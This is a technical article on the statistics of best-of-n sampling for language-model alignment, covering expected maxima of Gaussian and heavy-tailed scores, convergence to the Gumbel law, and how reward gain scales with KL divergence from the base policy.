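b ≈ √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n))

At n = 64, the corrected location is 2.20, compared with 2.88 from the leading term √(2 log n) and 2.15 for the exact b. Yano et al. and Faria and Smith both use the corrected location for best-of-n, multiplying it by σ and adding μ.

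The winner also fluctuates around b, and the size of the fluctuations depends on how steeply the tail falls there. For a threshold a little above b,

(1 − Φ(b + x/b)) / (1 − Φ(b)) ≈ e^(−x) · e^(−x²/(2b²))

When b is large, the second factor is close to 1 for moderate x, so the Gaussian tail just above b is approximately exponential with mean excess 1/b, or about 1/√(2 log n). The maximum M fluctuates on this scale, and b(M − b) follows the Gumbel law in the limit, as does the maximum of n exponential scores minus log n.

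The mean of the Gumbel law is Euler's constant, 0.577. It is positive because the law is skewed: a lucky winner tends to land further above b than an unlucky one falls below it. Adding 0.577 times the scale to the refined location gives

E[M] ≈ √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π − 1.154) / (2√(2 log n))

where 1.154 is twice Euler's constant. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper about random walks on networks, uses this formula with an error term of order 1/log n, and refers to Cramér for the proof.

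### Why the winning score varies less as n grows

The scale 1/√(2 log n) shrinks as n grows, so the winning scores from two best-of-1,000 runs on the same prompt tend to be closer together than those from two best-of-10 runs. The Gumbel distribution has a standard deviation of π/√6, about 1.28, so the winning score has a standard deviation of about 1.28σ/√(2 log n).

The best score varies less from run to run as n grows because the Gaussian tail falls more steeply at higher scores. The fraction of responses that would beat the winner is W/n, where W is a random number with mean 1 whose distribution hardly changes with n. A lucky run in which W is half its usual size is therefore about as likely at every n, but the luck adds fewer points when n is large. The score that one draw in 128 beats is 0.26σ higher than the score that one in 64 beats, while the score that one in two million beats is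 only 0.14σ higher than the score that one in a million beats.

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the standard deviation of the winning score for n up to 100 million. In the formula, this falls from 0.59σ at n = 10 to 0.43σ at 100, 0.35σ at 1,000 and 0.30σ at 10,000. Faria and Smith saw the same narrowing in simulations of 10,000 trials for each of several values of n.

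Correlated draws lack this guarantee, because a large shared component moves the maximum up and down however many draws there are. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* quotes a cruder result that holds for any mean-zero Gaussian scores: the probability that the maximum is more than t from its mean is at most 2e^(−t²/(2σ²)). For t = 3σ, this bound is 2.2%.

### The error at practical values of n

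The table gives the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian scores next to four approximations. "Refined" is the formula with the Gumbel mean included. The last two columns use Φ⁻¹, the Gaussian quantile function.

| n | Exact | √(2 log n) | Refined | Blom | Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.561/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 1.177 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.581 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 2.146 | 1.631 | 1.547 | 1.588 |
| 64 | 2.344 | 2.884 | 2.398 | 2.337 | 2.375 |
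| 100 | 2.508 | 3.035 | 2.556 | 2.499 | 2.535 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 3.717 | 3.272 | 3.227 | 3.258 |
| 10,000 | 3.852 | 4.292 | 3.873 | 3.836 | 3.862 |

The leading law overestimates the mean in every row, by 109% at n = 2, 21% at n = 100 and 11% at n = 10,000. DasGupta and colleagues computed the exact mean for much larger samples. At a billion draws it is 6.09, and the law still gives 6.44. They recommend that people stop using the law unless n is "fantastically large".

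Because √(2 log n) overestimates the typical maximum of n Gaussian draws, using it as a threshold can miss real signals. Donoho and Johnstone's method for finding weak signals in noise counts a measurement as a signal only if it exceeds √(2 log n), on the reasoning that n measurements of pure noise would rarely do so. DasGupta and colleagues simulated 10,000 measurements that contained 60 real signals. The usual threshold detected about 6 of them on average. Lower thresholds based on better formulas for the maximum detected up to about 14, but also mistook more noise for signals.

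The highest of n scores usually falls below √(2 log n). *Gaussian Extremes* (2020), a set of lecture notes, states that if the expected number of scores above a threshold tends to τ, the probability that none exceeds it tends to e^(−τ). For the threshold √(2 log n), the expected number is about 1/√(4π log n), which tends to zero, so the probability that no score exceeds it tends to one. The highest score exceeds this threshold in 11% of trials at n = 100 and in about 8% at n = 10,000.

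The leading law overstates the winner's score but understates how much extra draws add. Going from 10 draws to 100 raises the exact mean by 0.97σ and the law's estimate by 0.89σ. The difference grows over longer ranges. Under the law, doubling the expected maximum of best-of-10 takes 10⁴ = 10,000 draws, since log n has to quadruple, but the exact number is about 570. Estimating σ by dividing the average lead of best-of-64 winners by √(2 log 64) gives a value 19% too small.

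With the Gumbel mean included, the refined formula is 6% too high at n = 10, 2% at n = 100 and 1% at n = 1,000. Yano and colleagues report an average deviation of 3 to 4% for their extreme-value approximation at n = 32. Their method stops sampling early when more draws seem harmful, but because of this error it always draws at least 32 samples. In Faria and Smith's simulations, the Gumbel curve also fits the winning scores well from n = 32 onwards.

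### Better formulas for small n

For small n it's more accurate to start from the winner's percentile than from logarithms. The mean percentile of the winner is n/(n + 1), so an obvious estimate is the score at that percentile, Φ⁻¹(n/(n + 1)). It is too low, at 1.34 for n = 10, because the score rises faster and faster with the percentile near the top, and the luckiest winners pull the average up. Blom's formula from 1958 compensates by moving the percentile up a little:

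E[M] ≈ μ + σ · Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375) / (n + 0.25))

For n = 10, Blom's approximation evaluates the score at the 93.9th percentile instead of the 90.9th and gives 1.547, compared with the exact value of 1.539. Its error is below 0.03σ in every row of the table. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares it with Elfving's correction, which replaces 0.375 with π/8 (about 0.393) and n + 0.25 with n + 1 − π/4. Blom's version is more accurate for n below 48 and Elfving's for n of 48 or more.

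The last column of the table uses a result of DasGupta and colleagues. Let δ be the probability that a random score exceeds the expected maximum. They prove that nδ tends to e^(−γ), about 0.561, where γ is Euler's constant. This holds because M = Φ⁻¹(1 − W/n), which for large n is nearly linear in log W over the likely values of W. The average of log W is −γ, so setting W = e^(−γ) gives nearly the expected maximum. The resulting formula is less accurate than Blom's at n = 100 and more accurate at n = 10,000.

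For a spreadsheet without a Gaussian quantile function, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* offers a formula in logarithms only:

E[M] ≈ (0.2069 · log log n + 0.942)⁴

It gives 2.341 at n = 64 and 3.857 at n = 10,000.

This accuracy depends on the scores being Gaussian, and a smooth curve through measured maxima is weak evidence that they are. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits the line 0.659 + 0.396 log n to the exact Gaussian values from n = 2 to 300, and the line accounts for 98.9% of the variation. Growth proportional to log n is characteristic of an exponential tail, so over this range a plot of a Gaussian maximum could be mistaken for an exponential one with a smaller spread. The difference shows in the residuals, because the line is too high at small n, too low in the middle of the range, and too high again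 at large n.

### Why convergence is so slow

Fisher and Tippett wrote in 1928 that Gaussian maxima approach their limit "with extreme slowness". Hall (1979), in *On the rate of convergence of normal extremes*, measured the rate by the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the true distribution of the rescaled maximum and the Gumbel law. With the best choice of location and scale, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/log n. Halving it therefore requires squaring n, so going from a thousand draws to a million halves it, and halving it again takes a trillion.

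Convergence is slow because the Gumbel approximation treats the factor e^(−x²/(2b²)) as 1. Since b² is only about 2 log n, the factor approaches 1 slowly as n grows. If the tail above b were exactly exponential, the expected number of scores above b + 2/b would be e^(−2), or 0.135. With 64 Gaussian scores it is 0.066, about half that, and with a million it is 0.114, still 16% lower.

No choice of location and scale makes the gap shrink faster than 1/log n, and some choices do worse. With the refined location and the scale 1/√(2 log n), the gap shrinks only in proportion to (log log n)²/log n. Choices that reach the best rate still differ in the size of the error. Hall proved that the gap is at most 3/log n for one classical choice, though this bound is trivial below n = 21, where it exceeds 1. Gasull and colleagues lowered the bound to 1/log n, for n of 5 or more, by taking the exact b as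 the location and b/(1 + b²) as the scale. Their numerical results imply that at n = 1,000 the largest gap is about 1.5 percentage points with these constants and 5.3 with Hall's. With Hall's constants, the gap falls to 1.5 points only at about ten billion draws.

For best-of-n, the limit law is therefore more useful for explaining how the maximum grows than for predicting its value. Computing Φⁿ directly, or integrating numerically for the mean, is easy at any practical n and doesn't rely on convergence to the limit. Nair (1981), in *Asymptotic Distribution and Moments of Normal Extremes*, extends the analysis of convergence rates to the moments of the maximum, including its mean, which Pickands's theorem does not do.

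### The price of one more standard deviation

The tail probabilities give the number of draws needed to reach a target score. A single Gaussian score exceeds the mean by more than 2σ with probability 1 in 44, by more than 3σ with probability 1 in 741 and by more than 4σ with probability 1 in 31,574. The denominators are the sample sizes at which b reaches each target. The expected maximum reaches each target at a slightly smaller sample size, because it lies above b.

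| Target above the mean | Odds for one response | Draws for the expected maximum to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1 in 6.3 | 4 |
| 2σ | 1 in 44 | 28 |
| 3σ | 1 in 741 | about 440 |
| 4σ | 1 in 31,574 | about 18,500 |
| 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million | about 2 million |

Going from 2σ to 3σ multiplies the number of draws by about 16, from 3σ to 4σ by about 42 and from 4σ to 5σ by about 110. The tail estimate φ(t)/t explains the pattern. Moving the threshold from t to t + 1 divides the tail probability by about

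e^(t + 1/2) · (t + 1)/t

which is 44 at t = 3, close to the true ratio of the odds, 43. Each further standard deviation thus costs between two and three times as large a multiple as the one before.

Each thousandfold increase in the number of draws raises the expected top score by less. DasGupta and colleagues tabulate the score that one draw in a given number exceeds. It is 3.09σ for one in a thousand, 4.75σ for one in a million and 6.00σ for one in a billion. A further millionfold increase, to one in 10¹⁵, raises it only to 7.95σ.

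When each draw is a 12-hour agent run, like those of Wang and colleagues, these multiples soon become impractical. If such runs had Gaussian scores, raising the expected maximum to 3σ above the mean would take about 440 runs, or 220 days of agent time. Reaching 4σ would take 25 years of agent time, though the runs could go in parallel. Wang and colleagues got at least 81% of the gain from the first 50 of their roughly 100 runs. For gain measured from the average single run, a Gaussian predicts 90%, an exponential tail 84% and a uniform distribution 98%, so comparing 50 runs with 100 gives little evidence about which kind of tail the agents' scores have.

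## Sample count, KL divergence and the square-root law

The number of draws, n, measures how much computation best-of-n takes. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent number, because it changes the model itself and then draws one response per prompt. Researchers therefore compare the two methods by plotting reward against KL divergence from the original model, which is defined for any policy. If scores never tie, the divergence for best-of-n depends only on n and is a little less than log n. For Gaussian scores, replacing log n with the divergence turns the growth law √(2 log n) into √(2 KL), which is more accurate at practical values of n and is also the most that any method could gain at the same divergence.

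### The divergence of best-of-n

Selection makes a response at percentile u n·u^(n−1) times as likely, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over winners, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u over winners)

The winner's percentile is below e^(−x) with probability e^(−nx). This makes −log u an exponential random variable with mean 1/n, so the average of log u is −1/n and

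KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The first term is the logarithm of n, the largest factor by which best-of-n sampling can raise a response's likelihood. Only a response at the very top of the distribution would get this factor, and most winners rank slightly lower. A response at percentile 1 − 1/n becomes roughly n/e times as likely as before, so the divergence is about one nat below log n.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) reaches the same formula by converting the scores to exponential random variables. The conversion is valid because relabeling outcomes one to one leaves KL divergence unchanged. Many papers treated the formula as exact for any reward model until Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is only an upper bound, since ties and repeated responses make the true divergence smaller.

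Each additional nat of KL divergence multiplies the number of draws needed by about e, or 2.7. One nat takes about 6 draws, two nats 19, five nats 400 and ten nats 60,000. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger divergences. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) mentions that the divergence in its training runs typically stayed below 100 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10^44 draws to reach 100 nats.

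### The proxy gain in terms of KL

The table divides the exact expected gain over the mean, for Gaussian scores, by σ√(2 log n) and by σ√(2 KL).

| n | KL (nats) | Exact gain ÷ σ√(2 log n) | Exact gain ÷ σ√(2 KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.479 | 0.908 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.717 | 0.919 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.826 | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.872 | 0.943 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.897 | 0.950 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.911 | 0.955 |

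The KL version is 5 to 10% too high throughout, while the error of the log n version depends heavily on n. Because the KL version's error is nearly constant, a single factor corrects most of it. The formula 0.93 · σ√(2 KL) is within 2.5% of the exact gain for every n from 2 to 10,000, which is accurate enough for most planning. The KL version also gives a sensible estimate of how many draws it takes to double a gain. Doubling requires four times the divergence, which for best-of-10 is 5.6 nats, or about 740 draws. The exact number is 570, and the log n version gives 10,000.

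To see why KL works better, take σ = 1 and compare half the square of the gain with each quantity. If the gain were exactly √(2 KL), half its square would equal KL. Squaring the refined formula for the Gaussian maximum, halving it and dropping the terms that shrink with n leaves

(gain²)/2 ≈ log n − 0.69 − ½ log log n

while KL is approximately log n − 1. At n = 10,000 half the squared gain is 7.42, log n is 9.21 and KL is 8.21, so subtracting one nat removes more than half of the error. At n = 10 the three numbers are 1.18, 2.30 and 1.40, and it removes four fifths.

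KL has no ½ log log n term, so the difference between KL and half the squared gain grows without limit. But this difference shrinks to zero as a fraction of KL, so the ratio in the last column tends to 1.

### Two reasons for a square root

A plot of reward against √KL can be straight for two different reasons, only one of which involves Gaussian tails.

Suppose a chatbot uses best-of-2 on a randomly chosen tenth of requests and answers the rest normally. Its average score rises by a tenth of the best-of-2 gain, or 0.056σ for Gaussian scores. A response at percentile u becomes 1 + 0.1 · (2u − 1) times as likely, so no probability changes by more than 10%, and the KL divergence is only about 0.0017 nats. Using best-of-2 on a twentieth of requests instead would halve the gain and quarter the divergence, so the gain is proportional to √KL. This would also hold for uniform or exponential scores,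 with a different constant.

The general statement uses another measure of how far a policy has moved, the chi-squared divergence, written χ². It is the average, over responses from the base policy, of the squared difference between the ratio q(y)/p(y) and 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for any policy and any scores with standard deviation σ,

gain ≤ σ√χ²

For best-of-n, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which Mroueh lists with several other divergences. Substituting this into the inequality gives the bound of Hartley, David and Gumbel. When the probabilities change only slightly, χ² is approximately 2 KL, because the first-order terms cancel when the logarithm in the KL formula is expanded around 1. Small changes to the base policy therefore follow a square-root law whenever the scores have finite variance.

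Bai and colleagues used this kind of argument to explain a pattern in reinforcement learning. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that each model's reward was approximately linear in √KL during training. When the models shared one reward model, the lines were also roughly parallel. They reasoned that a small change to the policy changes KL at second order but should change reward at first order, because the initial policy was not optimized for reward and there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum. They concluded that most of the training must take place while the change to the policy is still small, and speculated that the line might be an upper bound on the reward at a given KL.

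The small-change approximation does not hold at several nats of KL divergence. At 10 nats, the new policy raises the probability of its responses by a geometric mean factor of about 22,000. For best-of-n the approximation fails early. √χ² and √(2 KL) are nearly equal for small changes, and at n = 2 they are 0.58 and 0.62, but they are 2.1 and 1.7 at n = 10, and 7.0 and 2.7 at n = 100. From about 10 draws onwards, a finite variance no longer guarantees that the gain follows √KL, and whether it does depends on the shape of the upper tail. The gain divided by σ√(2 KL) falls from 0.93 at n = 2 to 0.50 at n = 1,000 for uniform scores, and rises from 0.80 to 1.89 for exponential scores. It stays nearly constant only for scores with a Gaussian-like tail.

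The two reasons are compatible if a response is a long series of small pieces, such as tokens. Suppose the score is a sum of m independent contributions, each with standard deviation s, and the policy changes the distribution of each piece by a small KL divergence of k nats. Each piece then gains up to s√(2k). The total divergence is K = mk, which can be many nats even when k is tiny. The score's standard deviation is σ = s√m, so the total gain is up to m·s√(2k) = σ√(2K). The score is also approximately Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, so in this model the local argument and the Gaussian tail are two descriptions of the same thing, provided K is small compared with m.

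In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) analyze a model of this type, in which the reward of a sequence is the average reward of its symbols. They show that the best policy for the whole sequence adjusts each symbol separately and gives the same trade-off between reward and divergence as adjusting the sequence in one piece. They add that the symbols a real language model produces are certainly not independent and that its rewards are almost certainly not additive. For example, a reward model can give a low score to an otherwise excellent answer because of one wrong number, and a sum of small contributions describes such a score poorly.

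### The ceiling σ√(2K)

For Gaussian scores, Bai and colleagues' guess about an upper bound is correct, and the proof is short. Let p be the base policy, q any other policy with KL(q ‖ p) = K, and f any function of a response. Define a third policy that gives each response y a probability proportional to p(y)·e^(f(y)). The KL divergence from this third policy to q cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

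K − E_q[f] + log E_p[e^f] ≥ 0

where E_q and E_p are averages under q and p. Now choose f = s·(r − μ), where r is the score, μ its mean under the base policy and s any positive number. For Gaussian scores E_p[e^f] is e^(s²σ²/2), so

gain ≤ K/s + sσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The same minimization, with log n in place of K, gave the bound σ√(2 log n) for the expected maximum.

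*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives this proof and traces the √K dependence to 2016 research on bias in adaptive data analysis. Mroueh proves the bound for all sub-Gaussian scores and points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed it. The bound applies equally to reinforcement learning, best-of-n and any future method, and only a base policy whose scores have a heavier upper tail would raise it.

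Putting the KL formula into the ceiling gives a sharper bound on the expected maximum of n independent Gaussian scores:

E[M] ≤ μ + σ√(2 · (log n − (n − 1)/n))

At n = 2, the sharper bound allows a gain of 0.62σ, compared with 1.18σ under the older bound σ√(2 log n). The exact gain is 0.56σ. The sharper bound requires independent draws. If the draws cover the distribution so evenly that one always lands in the top 1/n, the winner's divergence is log n, and only the older bound applies.

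The third policy from the proof, with the optimal s, is the one policy that reaches the ceiling exactly. It is called the exponentially tilted policy, and it gives each response a probability proportional to p(y)·e^(s·r(y)). Tilting moves a Gaussian score distribution up by sσ² without changing its spread. The divergence K is s²σ²/2, so the gain is σ√(2K). Best-of-n comes close to this ceiling. For example, best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.62 nats and gains 2.51σ. At the same divergence, the tilted policy gains 2.69σ, and sampling at random from the top 2.7% of responses gains 2.31σ.

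Best-of-n falls short of the ceiling because its winning scores vary too little. The scores of best-of-100 winners have a standard deviation of 0.43σ, while the tilted policy's scores keep the original σ. This narrowing increases the KL divergence without raising the mean. For σ = 1, the difference between the KL divergence and half the squared gain, which is 0.47 nats at n = 100, exactly equals the KL divergence of the winning scores from a Gaussian with the same mean and the original standard deviation. The standard deviation of the winning scores shrinks like 1/√(2 log n), and the negative logarithm of that factor produces the ½ log log n term.

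Tilting is hard in practice because, as Khalaf and colleagues explain, drawing even one token from the tilted policy would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text. They propose best-of-Poisson, a substitute that takes little compute and picks the number of draws at random before each use. If scores are uniform, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted policy with the same average score. It would help little with Gaussian scores, because for large n the winner's percentile has almost the same distribution under best-of-Poisson as under ordinary best-of-n.

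Soft best-of-n, proposed by Verdun and colleagues, approaches the tilted policy as n grows for any bounded scores. It draws n responses and returns one of them at random, with probability proportional to e^(s·r). Their first bound on the remaining divergence from the tilted policy, which also covers Gaussian scores, is log(1 + C/n), where C is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of e^(s·r) to its mean. For Gaussian scores, C is e^(2K) − 1, or about 1,380 when K is 3.62 nats. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats would then take about 13,000 draws, for a gain of about 2.69σ. Ordinary best-of-n gains 3.9σ with the same number of draws.

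The better method therefore depends on whether the tighter limit is on draws or on KL divergence. When draws are limited, no selection rule gets more expected reward than taking the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the expected maximum of N draws as the upper limit for every rule that picks one of them. When the main goal is to stay close to the base policy and computation is plentiful, soft selection from a large pool gets more reward per nat of KL divergence.

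### What measurements of proxy reward show

Gao and colleagues made the most thorough measurements of proxy reward against KL. Their base policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and they used the formula to compute the KL divergence of best-of-n. They first collected data for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and later extended it to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, to test whether their fitted curves would predict the new data. The curves fitted to the earlier data predicted gold reward, including its eventual decline. The researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for proxy reward.

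The natural candidate was a straight line in √KL through the origin. It looked right but fitted poorly, because the measured best-of-n proxy scores were slightly concave, rising a little more slowly than the line as KL grew. They also tried the formula that worked for gold reward, which in terms of d = √KL is

d · (α − β·d)

with constants α and β fitted to the data. The fitted β was much smaller for proxy scores than for gold scores, as one would expect of a nearly straight curve. But when they extrapolated these fits to higher KL, the predictions were systematically too low. They describe a bend in the proxy scores at low KL, followed by roughly linear growth in √KL at higher values.

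For Gaussian scores, the ratio of gain to σ√(2 KL) rises from 0.908 at n = 2 to 0.955 at n = 60,000, so the gain should curve slightly upwards. A straight line fitted up to 6 nats would be about 2% too low at 10 nats. Averaging over prompts does not change this, since every prompt has the same KL at a given n, and averaging Gaussian gains only averages their σ. The measured curves bent downwards, so the known corrections to the Gaussian law cannot explain why the straight line failed, and the individual prompts' scores were probably not Gaussian. Gao and colleagues did not make this comparison, but it follows from the ratio table.

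A slight asymmetry would be enough. Skewness measures it, and is negative when the lower tail is longer than the upper one. For a small skewness κ, the gain of the tilted policy is approximately

σ · (x + κx²/6), where x = √(2K)

When κ is negative, this has the same form as d · (α − β·d). A skewness of −0.22 lowers the gain by about 5% at 1 nat and 13% at 6 nats, which outweighs the slight upward curve of the Gaussian. The best-of-n curve should bend in the same direction because best-of-n is close to the tilted policy.

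There is some evidence that reward scores are negatively skewed. Aouad and colleagues plotted the distribution of 8,192 scores for each of four prompts, which they chose without looking at the rewards. All four distributions had negative skewness, from −0.75 to −0.22. The scores came from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model rating responses from another company's language model, so they are little direct evidence about the proxies of 2022. Skewness also describes the whole distribution, and the later linear growth that Gao and colleagues saw suggests that the far upper tail could still have fallen off much like a Gaussian's.

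Reinforcement learning also gave proxy scores that eventually grew roughly linearly in √KL, but it needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score. Both methods have the same ceiling, and reinforcement learning was further below it. Gao and colleagues note that many changes to a policy are unrelated to reward but still add to the divergence. In their experiments, a KL penalty during training raised the proxy score at a given divergence, as expected if the penalty discourages such changes, but did not measurably improve the gold score. OpenAI makes a similar comparison in its post on Goodhart's law, describing best-of-n as a "brute force" approach that is more efficient than reinforcement learning per nat at small divergences but less efficient in computation at large ones.

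Later papers often describe these results more confidently than Gao and colleagues did. Mroueh says Gao and colleagues found that proxy gains scale as √KL for both methods, and Verdun and colleagues describe the relation similarly. The original paper also calls the proxy scores roughly linear in √KL, but it adds that a linear regression did not predict them very well outside the fitted range.

Newer measurements have not settled the question, mostly because they were made for other purposes. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt and found that proxy reward kept rising with n, but they did not fit a formula to it. Aouad and colleagues plotted proxy gains for 128 prompts and n up to 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, using proxies they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The law they fitted relates the highest gold reward to the number of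 comparisons. They also divided each proxy's gains by the standard deviation of its scores pooled over all prompts. That standard deviation includes differences between prompts, so it is larger than the typical σ within a prompt, and their curves would lie below σ√(2 KL) even if every prompt's scores were Gaussian.

Reinforcement learning runs are an even weaker test. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new training method with a standard one, PPO, by plotting reward-model score against KL at the end of training, with a different KL penalty for each run. The score did not rise steadily with KL, which the paper attributes to statistical noise in training. Each run gives only one point on the plot, whereas a single pool of responses gives the whole best-of-n curve.

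Such a pool is enough to answer the question. For each prompt, one would divide the estimated gain by that prompt's own σ√(2 KL) and plot the ratio against n. If the scores are Gaussian, the ratio rises from 0.91 at n = 2 to 0.95 at n = 10,000. A falling ratio means the upper tail is thinner than Gaussian, and a ratio that rises above 1 means it is heavier, since the ratio cannot exceed 1 for any sub-Gaussian score distribution with that σ.

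## Scores with heavier tails than the Gaussian

The ceiling σ√(2 KL) holds only for scores whose upper tail is no heavier than a Gaussian's. With exponential scores, best-of-n exceeds it at n = 5, so heavier tails need their own growth laws. Solving n · (1 − F(b)) = 1 for b gives the maximum's growth in n. Substituting KL + 1 for log n then gives its growth in KL, because the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − 1 to within 1/n.

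### Exponential tails

For exponential scores with mean 1, σ is also 1 and the expected maximum is the harmonic number H_n. The gain over the mean is H_n − 1, or in terms of divergence

gain ≈ KL + 0.577

Each further standard deviation of expected gain takes about e, or 2.7, times as many draws when scores are exponential, whereas for Gaussian scores the multiple rises from 16 for the third standard deviation to 42 for the fourth and 110 for the fifth. An expected gain of 3σ takes 31 draws from an exponential distribution and about 440 from a Gaussian. A gain of 5σ takes 227 draws from the exponential and about two million from the Gaussian.

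Only the far tail of the score distribution has to be exponential for b to grow logarithmically with n. If 1 − F(t) is close to C·e^(−t/h) at high thresholds, then b = h · log(Cn), and doubling n adds 0.69h to b. For the logistic distribution, h is 0.55σ, so doubling n adds 0.38σ, compared with 0.69σ for the exponential.

KL still limits the gain here. The proof of the Gaussian ceiling uses the average of e^(s·r) under the base policy, and for exponential scores this average is finite for s below 1, which is enough. Minimizing the bound over that range shows that the largest gain g (in standard deviations) available to any policy with K nats satisfies

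g − log(1 + g) = K

At the 3.62 nats of best-of-100, g is 5.5, so the ceiling is a gain of 5.5σ. Best-of-100 gains 4.2σ, which is 76% of the ceiling, compared with 93% for Gaussian scores. The policy that reaches the ceiling has exponentially distributed scores with 6.5 times the original mean and standard deviation. The scores of best-of-100 winners have a standard deviation of only 1.3σ.

### Stretched exponentials and lognormals

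A stretched exponential has the upper tail e^(−t^p) for some positive p, so the rule gives

b = (log n)^(1/p)

When the probability of a score above x falls like exp(−x^p), the exponent p sets how heavy the tail is. With p = 2 the tail has the Gaussian's shape, and the maximum of n scores grows like the square root of log n. With p = 1 the tail is exponential. When p is below 1, the tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so the scores are heavy-tailed, and the maximum grows like (log n)² for p = 1/2 and (log n)³ for p = 1/3. The gain grows like KL^(1/p). Statisticians call the distribution with this tail the Weibull distribution, but its maximum does not follow the Weibull limit law, which applies to scores with an upper bound.

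The case p = 1/2 has an exact answer, because such a score is the square of an exponential score. The highest square is the square of the highest, and the mean of a square is the squared mean plus the variance, so

E[M] = H_n² + (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sequence starts 2, 3.5, 4.72 and grows at the same rate as (log n)².

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound with the same power 1/p for any scores whose tails are at most this heavy, including correlated scores, and shows that the power cannot be improved. The constant is loose, as expected for such a general bound. For p = 1/2, the bound is 4 · (log(n + e))², which is 86 at n = 100, while the exact expected maximum for independent draws is 28.5.

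A lognormal score is e^(aZ), where Z is a standard Gaussian and a is the standard deviation of the score's logarithm. Products of many independent factors tend towards this shape, much as sums tend towards a Gaussian. The highest score comes from the highest Z, so for large n

b ≈ e^(a√(2 log n))

If the score is exp(aZ), with Z a standard Gaussian and a > 0, the expected maximum of n draws is roughly exp(a√(2 log n)) for large n. This grows faster than any power of log n but slower than any positive power of n. √(2 log n) overestimates the expected maximum of Z, and exponentiating magnifies the error. With a = 1 and n = 100, the formula gives 20.8, while the exact expected maximum is 13.6. Replacing √(2 log n) with √(2 KL), where KL is the divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the original one, gives 14.7. Doubling the expected maximum from its value at n = 100 takes about 10 times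 as many draws, and doubling it again takes about a further 15 times as many.

### Power laws

If the tail is C·t^(−α) with α above 1, the expected maximum is about Γ(1 − 1/α) · (nC)^(1/α). Replacing log n with KL + 1 gives

E[M] ≈ Γ(1 − 1/α) · C^(1/α) · e^((KL + 1)/α)

The score now grows exponentially in KL. With α = 3, each nat multiplies the expected maximum by 1.4, and 2.1 nats double it.

For large n, the index α matters more than the constant C. Suppose two base policies both score above 10 once in 1,000 responses, but one has the tail t^(−3) and the other 0.1 · t^(−2). The first is more likely to exceed any threshold below 10, and it has the higher expected maximum up to about 200 draws. Beyond that, the second has the higher expected maximum, by a margin that grows with n. Carpentier and Valko point out that the source with the heaviest tail often has a small mean, so methods that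 look for the highest mean perform poorly.

The index α also determines which averages exist. The mean of a positive quantity is the area under its tail curve. For high t the maximum exceeds t with probability close to nC·t^(−α), and the area under that curve is infinite when α is 1 or less. The number of draws only multiplies the area by n, so the mean is infinite even for a single draw. With α = 1 and C = 1, the highest score still has a median of about 1.44n, but its average over many runs never settles, because a rare run sooner or later outweighs all the earlier ones. For α between 1 and 2, the expected maximum is finite but σ is infinite. The bound of Hartley, David and Gumbel is then infinite too, and the maximum grows faster than the √n that the bound allows when σ is finite.

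### The gains compared

The table gives the gain over the mean in standard deviations. K is the KL divergence in nats, which is 3.6 at n = 100 and 8.2 at n = 10,000.

| Scores | Growth in n | Growth in K | Gain at n = 100 | Gain at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | √(2 log n) | √(2K) | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Logistic | log n | K | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Exponential | log n | K | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Stretched exponential, p = 1/2 | (log n)² | K² | 5.9 | 21.3 |
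| Lognormal, a = 1 | e^√(2 log n) | e^√(2K) | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | n^(1/3) | e^(K/3) | 5.5 | 32.0 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 draws multiplies the Gaussian gain by 1.5 and the Pareto gain by 5.8. At n = 100, the gains for the three heavy-tailed distributions in the table are within 8% of each other, and the stretched exponential has the largest, even though its maximum grows slowest of the three in the long run. Someone who measured a gain of 5.5σ at n = 100 could tell that the tail was heavier than exponential, but not whether to expect 21σ or 32σ from 10,000 draws.

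Using σ as the unit also causes problems. A power law with α below 4 has no finite fourth moment, so an estimate of σ from a sample depends heavily on whether the sample happens to contain a very high score.

### Heavy-tailed scores in the Gumbel domain

The lognormal is heavy-tailed but lies in the Gumbel domain, although many papers treat "heavy-tailed" and "Fréchet" as the same thing. Carpentier and Valko assign the Gumbel law to distributions that are "not too heavy tailed" and the Fréchet law to heavy-tailed ones. Yano and colleagues likewise pair light tails with Gumbel and heavy tails with Fréchet, and their example, the Pareto, does lie in the Fréchet domain.

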